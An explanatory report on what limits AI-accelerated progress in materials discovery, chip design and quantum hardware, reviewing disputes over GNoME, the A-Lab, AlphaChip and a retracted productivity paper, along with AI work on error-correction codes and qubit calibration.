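Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues at the University of Florida made TiPt₅Si, a compound of titanium, platinum and silicon, after finding it in public databases of predicted compounds (*Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, 2026). They melted the elements together in an electric arc several times, for 15 to 30 seconds each time, and then kept the sample at 1,000 °C for a week. To check its structure, they measured how it scattered X-rays, because regularly spaced atoms scatter X-rays at angles that depend on their arrangement. About 91% of the sample by weight had the predicted structure, and the group found no earlier report of the compound.

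Before a new compound can be used, somebody still has to find a useful property, measure it on a good sample, work out how to make the compound in quantity and test it in a product. That may never happen with TiPt₅Si, because it is mostly platinum, which is expensive.

Most other ways to make a crystal take much longer than arc melting. Basita Das, a materials scientist at MIT, told Helix (2026) that a chemist can produce one or two materials in five years. When the American government launched its Materials Genome Initiative in 2011, it estimated that a material usually takes 10 to 20 years to go from first research to first use. Reports of AI discoveries can refer to any stage of this process, so *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends that each study state whether it reports a design, a finished material, a measured property or a confirmed claim.

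### What a stability calculation shows

Most predictions start from density functional theory, which uses quantum mechanics to approximate the energy of an arrangement of atoms. A compound counts as stable if no mixture of other substances containing the same atoms has a lower energy.

Suppose elements A and B form a known compound, AB, whose energy is 100 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom below that of the separate elements. The atoms of a proposed new compound, A₃B, could instead form a mixture, half of them in AB and half in pure A, with an average energy of −50 meV per atom. If the calculated energy of A₃B is −60 meV per atom, the compound is 10 meV per atom below the mixture and should be stable. If it is −40, the compound could release energy by separating into AB and A. The lowest energies at each composition form a boundary called the convex hull, and databases list how far each candidate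 lies above or below it.

A compound's predicted stability depends on which competing substances researchers have already calculated, and on small errors in the energies. The Florida group tried 34 candidates, of which 31 appeared in more than one database. Of those 31, 14 were below the hull in one database and above it in another.

The calculation also describes a crystal at absolute zero, while chemists make crystals in furnaces. Heat favours disorder, in which similar elements share a set of positions at random instead of each occupying its own. At 1,000 °C, mixing two elements evenly over shared positions lowers the free energy by up to 76 meV per shared position. If half of a crystal's atoms sit in such positions, that is up to 38 meV per atom, more than the typical margin of around 25 meV for the candidates the Florida group made.

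A compound can also be stable and still not form, because the ingredients react to make something else first. Less stable compounds, meanwhile, can form. Prein, O'Leary and colleagues (2025), in *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*, point out that one large database listed 21 forms of silica within 10 meV of the hull, but cristobalite, one of the most common forms, was not among them. Researchers also can't tell from stability alone whether a compound conducts, what it costs or how long it lasts.

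### GNoME and its critics

The best-known list of predictions came from Google DeepMind in November 2023. In *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, Merchant and Cubuk (2023) announced that its GNoME system had found 2.2 million new crystals, including 380,000 that it predicted to be the most stable. GNoME had been trained on about 48,000 stable materials to estimate a crystal's energy much faster than the full calculation. In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, Kohli (2026), who set up the company's science programme, equates the list to 800 years of scientific progress.

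Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted materials by the time of the announcement, a figure repeated in Data Phoenix's *Deep learning tool GNoME aids in the discovery of 2.2M new crystals*. There seems to be no later count. These materials show only that some of the predictions describe real crystals. They make up about 0.2% of the list, but that isn't a success rate because the laboratories were not working through the list.

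Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. The two chemists picked ten of the stable structures at random and matched every one to a known structure. Many entries looked new only because the calculation had put nearly identical atoms in separate positions. For example, one entry gives terbium and samarium separate positions, though they have the same charge and almost the same size and would almost certainly mix in a furnace. Around 11% of the entries contain radioactive elements such as actinium, of which a ton of uranium yields less than a milligram.

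The list does go beyond known chemistry, though. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) examined a public sample of about 5,000 GNoME structures. Their atomic arrangements were ordinary, but their combinations of elements were almost absent from the experimental record. Chemists may therefore find some of them valuable, if they can be made.

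Google DeepMind's Kohli still calls all 2.2 million predicted compounds "new materials", but he accepts that researchers have to make and test the most promising ones. That is a reasonable defence of GNoME as a list of candidates, but it doesn't support the figure of 800 years, which counts compounds as discovered on the basis of their calculated energy alone.

### The A-Lab and the dispute over what it made

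On the day of the GNoME announcement, a team in Berkeley, California, described a laboratory that could make such compounds without people. In the A-Lab, robots mix powders, heat them and take X-ray patterns, and software interprets the patterns and picks the next recipe. The team reported making 41 "novel" compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, publicly questioned the results within weeks. He then co-wrote *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. About two-thirds were probably disordered versions that chemists already knew, and most of the others had also appeared in earlier reports.

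Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, replied that the compounds were real. He conceded that a person could analyse the patterns better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, Chemistry World reports. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues later clarified that "novel" had meant new to the laboratory's software, not to science. They removed one compound that the software had seen in training and reanalysed the other 40 by hand. They confirmed 36 and found four inconclusive, so the corrected score is 36 out of 57.

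The correction supports the claim that robots can follow and improve recipes quickly, but leaves little evidence that the A-Lab discovered anything in those 17 days. Ceder's reply understates the importance of the analysis. The software chooses each recipe partly from its reading of the previous result, so misidentifying a product can lead it to choose the next recipe badly.

The synthesis took 17 days, and the correction appeared more than two years later, in 2026. Publishing caused much of that delay, but the episode shows that interpretation can limit a field once robots do the synthesis. Better analysis would have helped with most of the disputed compounds, since the X-ray patterns already existed. Other cases require a different measurement. Iron and cobalt scatter X-rays almost identically, so in two of the Florida samples the signal that would show whether the two metals are ordered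 was at most 0.04% as strong as the main signal. Neutron beams distinguish the metals easily but require a reactor or an accelerator.

Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, reports that the A-Lab now works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, but that a jammed rack or a spilled sample stops it until a graduate student steps in.

### How often predicted compounds turn out to be makeable

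Later groups have tried to choose their targets more carefully. Prein and colleagues, most of them at the Paris company Altrove, trained a model to predict which compounds a laboratory could make. They narrowed 4.4 million structures down to 24, which they tried to make in an automated laboratory. The experiments took three days. Eight samples stuck to their crucibles and could not be examined. Seven of the other 16 matched their targets, but only one of the seven was completely new.

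In the Florida test, eight of the 34 candidates formed the predicted structure or another ordered one at the same composition, and three of the eight were already in the literature. Ten others formed disordered versions. Di Gianluca and colleagues also cite two earlier tests. One group stayed within one well-understood family of compounds, defined by its 18 outer electrons per formula unit, and succeeded almost every time. Another tried sulfides and selenides and made none of its targets.

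| Test | Candidates tried | Formed | New to science |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Lab, after correction | 57 | 36, including partly disordered versions | None, according to Leeman and colleagues |
| Altrove | 24, of which 16 could be examined | 7 | 1 |
| Florida | 34 | 8 | 3, by a strict standard |
| Family with 18 outer electrons | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| Sulfides and selenides | 15 | 0 | 0 |

Chemical knowledge could explain much of this variation. Smit and Garcia (2026) argue in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery* that AI can produce real materials only when combined with such knowledge, because data are scarce and synthesis is complicated.

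The Florida group found three simple criteria that would have improved its choices. A candidate had to lie below the hull in one particular database, have less than a 20% chance of disorder according to a model, and have atoms that stayed in place when nudged in a simulation. Eight of the 11 candidates that met all three criteria formed, while none of the other 23 did. But the group found the criteria after seeing the results, so the criteria will probably work less well on new compounds.

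AI can also help find the recipe for making a compound. Sheng, Torrisi and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing like a chemist*, wanted thin films of Rb₃BiI₆, a compound of rubidium, bismuth and iodine that they could not find in any earlier experiment. They had a language model read the literature and suggest starting conditions, used a special camera to score each film within ten minutes, and had an algorithm choose the next conditions. In the first batch, nine of the 36 films made from the language model's suggestions were among the best trade-offs between the quality measures, compared with three of 36 from evenly spread conditions. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the language model had also narrowed the range of conditions and the group ran each full search only once.

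### The paper that MIT disowned

None of these tests shows whether AI makes a company's materials scientists more productive. For about six months, many people thought Toner-Rodgers (2024) had answered that question in *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. The paper described a large American company that gave an AI tool to 1,018 scientists in random order. It reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and that the number of new product prototypes rose by 17%. It also reported that the best scientists nearly doubled their output, while the bottom third gained little because they wasted time testing bad suggestions.

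If this had been true, it would have been excellent evidence for forecasters, because it followed ideas through the laboratory into prototypes and would have shown that physical work did not cancel out the gains from better ideas. According to *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the *Atlantic*, the *Wall Street Journal* and *Nature*'s news section covered the paper. Dozens of academic works cited it, and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours used it in its case that human-level AI could arrive by 2030. The European Central Bank and the Congressional Research Service also cited it, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*.

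In May 2025 MIT, where Toner-Rodgers had been a doctoral student, disowned the paper. MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) states that the university has "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". In it, the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom Toner-Rodgers had thanked in the paper, say that nobody should rely on the findings. Privacy law prevents MIT from publishing its review, so the public doesn't know whether the experiment took place.

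A materials scientist might have doubted the paper much earlier. The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!* points out that very few companies employ so many people to look for new materials, let alone in fields as different as metals and biomaterials. The doubted paper also compared the structures of all these materials on a single scale, which would be extremely hard, and almost all its results were clear and statistically significant.

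Forecasters should discard the paper's figures, but its withdrawal is not evidence that AI has no effect. The remaining evidence is weaker. For *Researchers' Perspectives on AI in Manufacturing and Materials Science* (2025), Nelson, Olugbade and colleagues interviewed 32 American academics who already used AI, mostly to model materials and manufacturing processes. The interviewees said AI made searching for designs cheaper and faster. Such interviews can't show how many more materials researchers made as a result.

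### Materials that beat existing ones

There are still few examples of AI-chosen materials outperforming established ones. One of the best comes from CRESt, a robotic system that MIT researchers reported in 2025. To find a catalyst for fuel cells that run on formate, a simple salt, it explored more than 900 chemical compositions and ran 3,500 electrochemical tests over three months. The best catalyst combined eight elements and gave 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. Part of that gain came from replacing an expensive metal with cheaper ones, so the power itself rose by much less. CRESt found this catalyst by learning from its test results rather than by predicting it in advance.

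Claims that predicted compounds are new have fared worse. Microsoft demonstrated its MatterGen system with a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen that the system proposed and a laboratory then made. Juelsholt, in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, found that this compound, first made in 1971, was already in MatterGen's training data.

Some companies now have their own laboratories. In a test, Altrove went from a list of candidates to X-ray results within days, but it only identified the crystals and did not compare their performance with anything on the market. Ekin Dogus Cubuk, one of GNoME's lead developers, left Google DeepMind and co-founded Periodic Labs, which raised $300 million in 2025 to build automated laboratories. He evidently expects physical results to be more valuable now than a longer list of predictions.

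### The seven tests for discovery and adoption

The tests give different answers for discovering a compound, which means making and identifying it, and for adopting it in a product.

Fabrication seems to be the limit on discovery, judging by both the time each step takes and the backlog of predicted compounds. Making a sample takes days or weeks, far longer than predicting a compound. In 2023, A-Lab attempted 57 targets in 17 days. At that pace, one such lab would need about 310 years to attempt all 380,000 of GNoME's stable structures.

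But much of that backlog isn't worth making, and the hit-rate test suggests that insight is a limit. If the Florida group had made its samples one at a time, at a week each, it would have needed 34 weeks. Working twice as fast would have cut this to 17 weeks. Making only the 11 candidates that met the three criteria would have cut it to 11, with the same eight successes. Even if the criteria work only moderately well on new compounds, choosing better could save about as much time as working faster. Better choices also depend on knowing which attempts failed, and chemists rarely publish those.

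The foresight test also points to insight as the limit in at least one famous case. Chemists had known magnesium diboride since the 1950s, and many laboratories could have tested it for superconductivity, but nobody found that it was a superconductor until 2001. Predicting more new compounds doesn't help researchers discover what known ones can do, and Cheetham and Seshadri argue that most breakthroughs in materials have come from exploring known compounds.

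The earlier prediction that fabrication limits materials research is therefore too broad. It fits best when researchers need one particular compound in a usable form, such as a pure crystal or a smooth film, and have to adjust the recipe repeatedly. It fits less well when any new compound would count as a success.

Predicting new compounds became far easier in 2023. No surge of new products has followed, but three years is too short to judge the effect, because adoption usually takes more than ten. If a material takes 15 years to reach the market and discovery takes the first three, instant discovery would make the whole process only 1.25 times as fast.

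Fabrication limits adoption at first, because a process that makes a few grams may not work for a tonne. After that, slow experiments limit it. Suppose a new battery material has to survive 2,000 charging cycles of eight hours each. One test takes 22 months, and testing three successive versions takes five and a half years, even if the laboratory tests many cells at once. A reliable forecast from the first 100 cycles would cut each test to about five weeks. AI may be able to make such forecasts for familiar batteries, but for a new material somebody first has to run enough cells until they fail.

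## Chip design: layout, verification and the factory

Chip designers can simulate most of a chip's behaviour before anyone makes it, whereas battery researchers often have to wait for real cells to fail. Simulation is valuable because sending one advanced design to the factory can cost tens of millions of dollars, and the chips take months to arrive.

### From an idea to working silicon

A chip project has six main stages:

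1. **Architecture.** Engineers decide what the chip should do, how fast it should run and what its main parts are.
2. **Logic design.** They describe the circuits in a language such as Verilog, which looks like computer code but describes parts that all work at the same time.
3. **Verification.** They simulate the design and look for cases in which it does the wrong thing.
4. **Physical layout.** Software turns the description into logic gates, and engineers use more software to place the gates and wire them together.
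5. **Tape-out.** The company sends the layout to the factory, which makes a set of masks, the stencils for printing each layer of the chip.
6. **Returned silicon.** The factory processes the wafers, and engineers test the finished chips. If they find a serious fault, they correct the design and order a new version, called a respin.

The stages overlap in practice. Verification, for example, starts as soon as some of the logic exists and continues during layout.

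A new leading-edge chip costs well over $400 million and takes a team of hundreds 18 to 36 months, according to *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026). The paper gives no source for these figures and comes from Verkor, which develops an AI system for designing chips. Simpler chips cost far less. Advanced wafers typically spend around three months in the factory before packaging.

Verification takes roughly half of project time, according to Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, a survey of 604 people who work on chip projects. Most of their projects were behind schedule.

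### What a simulator can check

A simulator calculates how the circuits respond in each clock cycle. Engineers compare the results with those of a reference model, a simpler program they trust to give the right answers. A failed test takes only computing time, and the engineers can then look at any signal inside the design, which is very hard to do in a finished chip.

Simulating a chip is slow. A detailed simulation running at 1,000 clock cycles a second would need about 12 days to simulate one second of a chip that runs at a billion. Machines called emulators are much faster, but engineers still can't try every combination of software and data. A simulation of the logic also leaves out physical effects, such as a drop in voltage when many circuits switch at once.

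Faults therefore often go undetected until the chip comes back from the factory. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*, only 5% of respondents who worked on custom chips said the first silicon was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. The 2024 figure was itself the lowest in more than 20 years, according to Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*. Logic errors remain a major reason chips have to be revised and made again, but respondents also blamed firmware, power, timing and security.

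The 5% figure may overstate the problem. The survey included many people who work on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to verify, and some respins change only a few masks. Siemens also sells verification tools. Even so, most of these projects needed more than one fabrication run.

### AlphaChip and its critics

The best-known use of AI in chip design is for one step of physical layout, the placement of macros. These are large ready-made blocks, mostly memory, that engineers position before software places the much smaller gates. In June 2021, Google researchers reported in *Nature* that an AI system, later named AlphaChip, could place a chip's macros in under six hours. They described its layouts as at least comparable to those of human experts on all key measures.

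AlphaChip places macros on a grid one at a time. After placing the last one, it gets a score based on wire length, how tightly the parts are packed and how congested the wiring is. Over many attempts, it learns which placements score well. The score is a substitute for testing the finished layout, because completing the layout after every attempt would take too long.

Other researchers questioned whether AlphaChip was better than existing methods. In 2022 a second group at Google wrote that AlphaChip performed worse than simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s that makes random changes and accepts bad ones less often as it runs. A Google committee decided that the group's experiments did not support its conclusions. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, published their own test in 2023, which was also critical of AlphaChip. Igor Markov, who had co-written the second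 Google group's paper, then reviewed the evidence and accused AlphaChip's developers of cherry-picking and misreporting.

*Nature* investigated and concluded in April 2024 that there was "little that actually needs correcting". That September it published an addendum in which the developers clarified their methods. Google also released a version of AlphaChip trained on 20 blocks from its own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs).

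In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) denied any misconduct and argued that the San Diego test was unfair. The testers had not first trained AlphaChip on other chips, a step that Goldie and colleagues called its key advantage. They had also used much less computing power, stopped some training runs too early and chosen older chip technologies. Goldie and colleagues added that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software.

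The San Diego group then repeated its test with these objections in mind in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023, revised late 2025). The group used Google's trained version, about ten times as many data-collecting processes as before and twice the suggested number of training rounds. It also added designs in 7-nanometre technology.

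In nine test cases, simulated annealing got a better score than the trained AlphaChip in six and shorter wires in seven, while AlphaChip had better timing in six. Human experts generally beat AlphaChip on the larger designs. The experts took under 12 hours for each design, a commercial program took between a few minutes and two hours, and AlphaChip took 36 to 113 hours. The group estimated that Google's suggested set-up would have run AlphaChip about 2.6 times as fast as its own computers did, but even at that speed the fastest run would have taken about 14 hours.

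The group also found that AlphaChip's score is a poor guide to which of several good placements will produce the best finished chip. Among 30 good placements of one design, the rank correlation between the score and the final result was 0.32 for power and only 0.09 for total timing violations. The score may still be useful for rejecting bad placements because, as with drug candidates, looking only at the best ones makes a test seem worse than it is.

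As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published outside reproduction of the 2021 claims. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (April 2026), by other researchers, criticises AlphaChip for needing too many attempts to learn.

Google's best evidence is that it uses AlphaChip in its own products. Goldie and colleagues report that AlphaChip produced 10, 15 and 25 layouts for three successive TPU generations. They also describe a blind internal comparison from 2020 in which it beat one commercial program 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with a few ties, but the software licences prevent Google from publishing the details. AlphaChip may well work better on TPU blocks, which resemble its training data, than on the public designs. Outsiders can't check this without Google's designs, and the public tests don't support the claim that it generally outperforms experts.

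### What a faster layout saves

Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* claims that AlphaChip produces layouts in hours that take people weeks or months. Even if this is right, it shortens a whole project only slightly. If placing macros takes one month of a 26-month project, doing it instantly saves about 4% of the time.

Google's tape-outs did not obviously speed up as AlphaChip did more of the layout. Goldie and colleagues date the tape-outs of three TPU generations to August 2020, September 2021 and October 2022, so both gaps were 13 months. This is weak evidence, because the chips also became more complex and Google may prefer to release one a year.

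Fast layout could save further time by giving logic designers earlier feedback. They often learn only after layout that a signal arrives too late, and then have to change the logic and repeat much of the work. Krishna and colleagues call such last-minute changes the most expensive and painful part of chip design.

### AlphaEvolve and Google's TPUs

Google has also used AI on the logic itself. AlphaEvolve is an agent that writes many versions of a program, scores them and uses the best as the starting point for more. In 2025 it found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU and rewrote the Verilog without them. TPU designers confirmed the new version was correct. But the ordinary software that turns Verilog into gates found the same saving independently, so the finished chip would have been much the same without AlphaEvolve.

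A later contribution seems more substantial. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the agent is now a regular tool in TPU design and proposed a counterintuitive circuit efficient enough that Google built it into its next generation of TPUs. The company doesn't describe the circuit or say how much it improved the chip. Google Cloud, which sells access to AlphaEvolve, claims that the agent "accelerated the design" of the TPUs, but doesn't say how much time it saved.

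### Agents that design whole chips

Some AI agents now take a small design through every stage up to tape-out. The best-documented example is Verkor's Design Conductor. Krishna and colleagues gave it a 219-word description of a simple processor. Within 12 hours and without human help, it had written and tested the logic and produced several complete layouts.

Design Conductor relied heavily on the simulator, running test programs on its design and comparing every step with a reference model. When a register received the wrong value, the system traced the error to instructions that the processor should have discarded after a jump, then corrected the logic. It also made mistakes that an experienced engineer would probably have avoided. At one point it assumed that fewer lines of code meant a shorter signal path, which is false for hardware, and the timing reports revealed the mistake.

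The final processor ran at 1.48 gigahertz in simulation, short of the 1.6 requested, and was about as fast as a cheap laptop processor from 2011. Its layout used an academic model of a 7-nanometre process, so no factory could make it as designed. Krishna and colleagues still consider experienced architects essential for commercial designs.

Later agents have taken on harder tasks. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) describes how a new version took about 80 hours to design an accelerator for running AI models. In *Multi-Agent AI Design of a Nanowatt Biomedical Low-Pass Filter* (2026), a group of agents designed an analogue circuit, which handles continuous voltages instead of ones and zeros. One agent turned published papers into testable hypotheses, another simulated variants alongside a control, and others checked the results and drew the layout.

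These times were measured, but they cover small designs up to layout, not a commercial chip from start to finish. Most claims about commercial chips come from companies that sell the tools. Cognichip claims to cut design from months to days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times*, and Design & Reuse's *Siemens EDA Says AI Can Cut Chip Design Time* reports a claimed reduction of up to tenfold. Downing (2026), in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*, notes that the three main toolmakers mean different things by "autonomous" and that their agents still depend on older software for calculations and checks. None of these claims comes with dates for comparable finished chips made with and without AI.

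AI is already common in verification. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification*, 83% of respondents reported using it beyond trials, most often for debugging and writing tests, though only 9% had integrated it broadly. The survey's definition of AI included older machine-learning methods. Respondents reported higher productivity and faster debugging, but first-silicon success fell. Chips became more complex over the same period, so the fall doesn't show that AI failed to help.

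### A project in which AI halves the design time

The table gives made-up but plausible durations for one chip, in months, and treats the stages as if they ran one after another.

| Stage | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 2 | 1 |
| Logic design | 4 | 2 |
| Verification | 10 | 5 |
| Physical layout | 4 | 2 |
| Factory, including packaging | 4 | 4 |
| Testing the returned silicon | 2 | 2 |
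| Total | 26 | 16 |

Halving all the design and verification work would shorten the project from 26 months to 16, a speedup of about 1.6. Krishna and colleagues expect agents to cut the time to tape-out about sixfold, from 18–36 months to 3–6. In this example, the 20 months before tape-out would fall to 3.3, and the whole project would take 9.3 months, a speedup of 2.8.

Most projects also need a respin. Suppose finding and correcting the fault takes three months, manufacturing four and testing two. The project without AI then takes 35 months. If AI also halves the time needed to find and correct the fault, the project takes 23.5 months, and the speedup falls to 1.5. If AI instead finds the fault before tape-out, the project needs no respin and takes 16 months instead of 35, a speedup of 2.2. Finding more faults early could therefore matter as much as working faster.

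### Developing a new manufacturing process

Chip designers usually rely on a manufacturing process that already works. Process engineers develop the next one, with smaller transistors or a new transistor structure, and they depend much more on physical trials. They make wafers, find out what went wrong, change a step and make more. A complete run involves many hundreds of steps and takes months. The most advanced machines for printing circuit patterns cost well over $100 million each, so few organisations can do this work.

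Much of the effort goes into raising the yield, which is the share of chips on a wafer that work. In the simplest model, defects fall at random and any defect ruins the chip:

yield = e^(−A × D)

Here A is the chip's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. At one defect per square centimetre, 37% of one-square-centimetre chips work. With a tenth as many defects, 90% work. At that lower defect density, a large AI chip of six square centimetres would still have a yield of only 55%.

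Engineers reduce D gradually by tracing each type of defect to its cause. A factory can start new wafers every day and try many changes in parallel, but it may take months to see how a change to an early step affects the finished chips. Engineers shorten the wait by measuring wafers partway through and by running only a few of the steps, although some problems appear only after the full process.

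Suppose developing a new process takes eight full runs, one after another, each with three months to make the wafers and one month for measurement and analysis, or 32 months in total. Making the measurement and analysis instantaneous would cut this to 24 months. Halving the wafer-making time would cut it to 20, as would avoiding three of the eight runs through better choices.

AI could help with those choices, but there is hardly any public evidence of its effect on yield, which factories guard closely. In one of the few documented uses, the start-up Substrate used AlphaEvolve to speed up its lithography simulations, which calculate how a pattern will print on a wafer. Google DeepMind reports that the simulations now run several times as fast, which allows much larger ones, but it doesn't report higher yields or fewer wafer runs.

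### The seven tests for design and process development

Factories publish little about their development work, so most of the entries for process development rest on its general features.

| Test | Chip design | Process development |
|---|---|---|
| Time accounting | Mostly design and verification | Mostly wafer runs |
| Backlog | Most projects are late, often with unfinished verification | Probably more proposed changes than wafers to try them on |
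| Past cheapening | Computing became vastly cheaper, but verification still takes half of project time | Cheaper simulation has not removed the need for full runs |
| Foresight | Logic errors are in the design files before tape-out | Many defects appear only on real wafers |
| Stand-in quality | Good for logic, weaker for whole systems running real software | Useful for single steps, weak for the full process |
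| Hit rate | About 5% of projects succeed with their first silicon | Unknown |
| Serial depth | Usually at least two trips to the factory | Many successive changes |

Chip design is still mainly limited by insight, and most of all by verification, even though failures in finished chips are frequent. Such failures were to count as evidence against the earlier prediction that insight limits design and checking, and they do show that simulation replaces silicon less completely than the prediction assumed. But a logic error found in a finished chip was already in the design files, and a better test could have revealed it without new physical data. In the example with one respin, avoiding the respin saves nine months and halving the design and verification work saves 11.5 months, while making the factory twice as fast saves only four months. Faults that nobody could have simulated are an exception,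 because engineers need real chips to find them.

Fabrication probably limits process development, unless better choices could avoid well over a third of the wafer runs. If AI speeds up design much more than process development, companies will be able to produce more specialised chips with each generation of transistors, but the next generation won't arrive much sooner.

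## Quantum hardware: error correction, calibration and device making

People who build superconducting quantum processors also have to wait for wafers, but much of the work on quantum computers doesn't require new ones. Theorists can invent better ways to correct errors and test them in simulation, and operators can retune a finished machine many times a day. Error correction, calibration and device making may therefore have different limits.

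### Qubits and their errors

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a qubit can be in a superposition, a combination of both. A group of qubits can hold a combination of all the values that the same number of bits could take. Reading the group yields only one of those values, so a quantum algorithm has to make the wrong answers cancel out first. Theorists know how to do this for certain problems, such as simulating molecules and factoring large numbers. Fast enough factoring would break RSA, a common type of encryption.

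Heat, stray photons and flaws in the material all disturb qubits, and a useful calculation may need billions of operations. Engineers use four main measures of progress:

- **Coherence time** is how long a qubit keeps its quantum state.
- **Gate error** is the chance that a single operation fails. Ideally it is about the duration of the operation divided by the coherence time, according to *How to Build a Quantum Supercomputer* (2024). A 50-nanosecond operation on a qubit with a coherence time of half a millisecond would then fail once in 10,000 attempts.
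- **The number of qubits** is roughly 1,000 to 1,200 in the large machines that *Quantum Horizon* (2026) lists.
- **Physical qubits per logical qubit** is how many real qubits it takes to make one reliable one.

Engineers build a reliable qubit from several physical ones. As Naru News' *What is quantum error correction* explains, a code spreads the information over the physical qubits and measures only whether they disagree. Engineers can't simply keep three copies and take a majority vote, because an unknown quantum state can't be copied and reading it destroys the superposition. If physical errors are rarer than a certain threshold, using more qubits reduces errors in the encoded information.

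The standard method, the surface code, uses 2d² − 1 physical qubits for each logical qubit, where the distance, d, is the smallest number of errors that can change the stored information unnoticed. Raising d by 2 divides the logical error rate by a roughly constant factor, which was 2.14 in a 2024 experiment at Google.

Suppose a logical qubit with a distance of 7 fails once in 1,000 cycles of error correction, and an algorithm can tolerate only one failure in a trillion cycles. If each increase of 2 in distance divides the error rate by 2.14, the code needs a distance of 63, or 7,937 physical qubits. If better devices halved the physical error rate, that factor would double and the starting error rate would fall 16-fold, so a distance of 33, or 2,177 physical qubits, would be enough. A better code can also save qubits without any change to the devices.

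### AI-designed decoders, codes and circuits

A decoder is a program that uses the pattern of disagreements to work out which errors probably occurred. In November 2024 Google DeepMind and Google Quantum AI introduced AlphaQubit, a neural network that learned this task from hundreds of millions of simulated examples and then from thousands of measurements on a real processor. It made 6% fewer errors than the most accurate earlier method, which was impractically slow, and 30% fewer than a fast standard method. But AlphaQubit was also too slow to correct errors in a superconducting machine in real time. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) bases its estimates on a new set of checks every microsecond.

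Later work has tried to improve speed and accuracy together. *Evolving Decoding Algorithms for Quantum Error Correction* (2026) describes a search that repeatedly altered small decoding programs and kept the best. Some were faster than the reference decoder and made fewer errors. Two other published decoders were more accurate still but needed several times as much computation. The search depended on experts, who had first written a programming language for decoders. Just rewriting a known decoder in that language revealed a change that made it 41 times as fast but less accurate.

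Better codes can save far more qubits. Some newer codes need only about a tenth as many physical qubits per logical qubit as the surface code, according to *Large-Language-Model Discovery of Quantum LDPC Codes through Structured Concept Evolution* (2026), which uses a language model to search for more of them. *OmniQEC* (2026) presents an AI system that proposes codes, works out how to run their checks and simulates the results. Its codes outperformed two well-known codes of the newer type with budgets of 98 and 240 physical qubits. *Mitten Codes* (Ivezic, 2026) describes simulations by Caltech and the company Oratomic that fit 195 logical qubits into 975 data qubits, or five data qubits per logical qubit, not counting the extra qubits that run the checks.

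AI has also reduced the resources that quantum algorithms need. Gu, Kemeny and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models*, had Anthropic's Claude design circuits for eight common building blocks of quantum algorithms. A separate program checked each design and scored it by multiplying the number of qubits by the number of Toffoli gates, a resource-intensive type of operation. In seven of the eight tasks, Claude's designs used fewer qubits and fewer Toffoli gates than the best published designs. Some were better by a factor of ten or more, according to Anthropic's *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026).

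In the eighth task, Claude found a new way to calculate reciprocals in modular arithmetic. A quantum circuit can't discard an intermediate value, so it has to keep the value in extra qubits until it can undo the steps that produced it. The new circuit saves space by working out some of its earlier steps from values it still holds. 林 (2026) reports in *Claude提出新量子電路，如何省下計算過程的「草稿」？* that one task took about 53 hours, during which people gave Claude initial instructions and occasionally asked it to search more widely. The savings are calculated, not measured, because nobody has run the circuits on a quantum computer.

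Ordinary computers can't fully simulate large quantum circuits, and checks on sample inputs may miss rare failures. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Kohli, 2026) describes AI agents that addressed this by writing quantum programs in the proof language Lean and proving both their correctness and their resource use. They improved on earlier programs 290-fold for quantum arithmetic and 11-fold, 8-fold and 2.5-fold for simulations relevant to fusion, photochemistry and drug metabolism. Improving one component doesn't improve a whole algorithm equally. If arithmetic accounted for half of an algorithm's resource use, for example, a 290-fold improvement would cut the total by slightly less than half.

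### Calibration by AI agents

Each calibration trial is quick because it can be run on an existing device. In *Millisecond-Scale Calibration and Benchmarking of Superconducting Qubits* (2026), a programmable chip in the control electronics measured a qubit's lifetime in 9.8 milliseconds. The usual method took about 250 milliseconds, mostly because of data transfer, software delays and more measurement points.

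Xu and colleagues' AI agent calibrated most of a 112-qubit chip. They attribute its speed mainly to working nonstop and diagnosing odd signals in less than a second. The agent and an expert measured nearly identical qubit lifetimes, with a median of 96 microseconds. But the qubits kept their phase for a median of 7.9 microseconds at the agent's settings, compared with 14.4 at the expert's.

In a direct comparison on 16 qubits, the two agreed on 14. On the remaining qubits, the agent's settings gave slightly higher gate fidelity (the share of operations that succeed). The agent did not calibrate two-qubit operations, which usually cause more errors than single-qubit ones.

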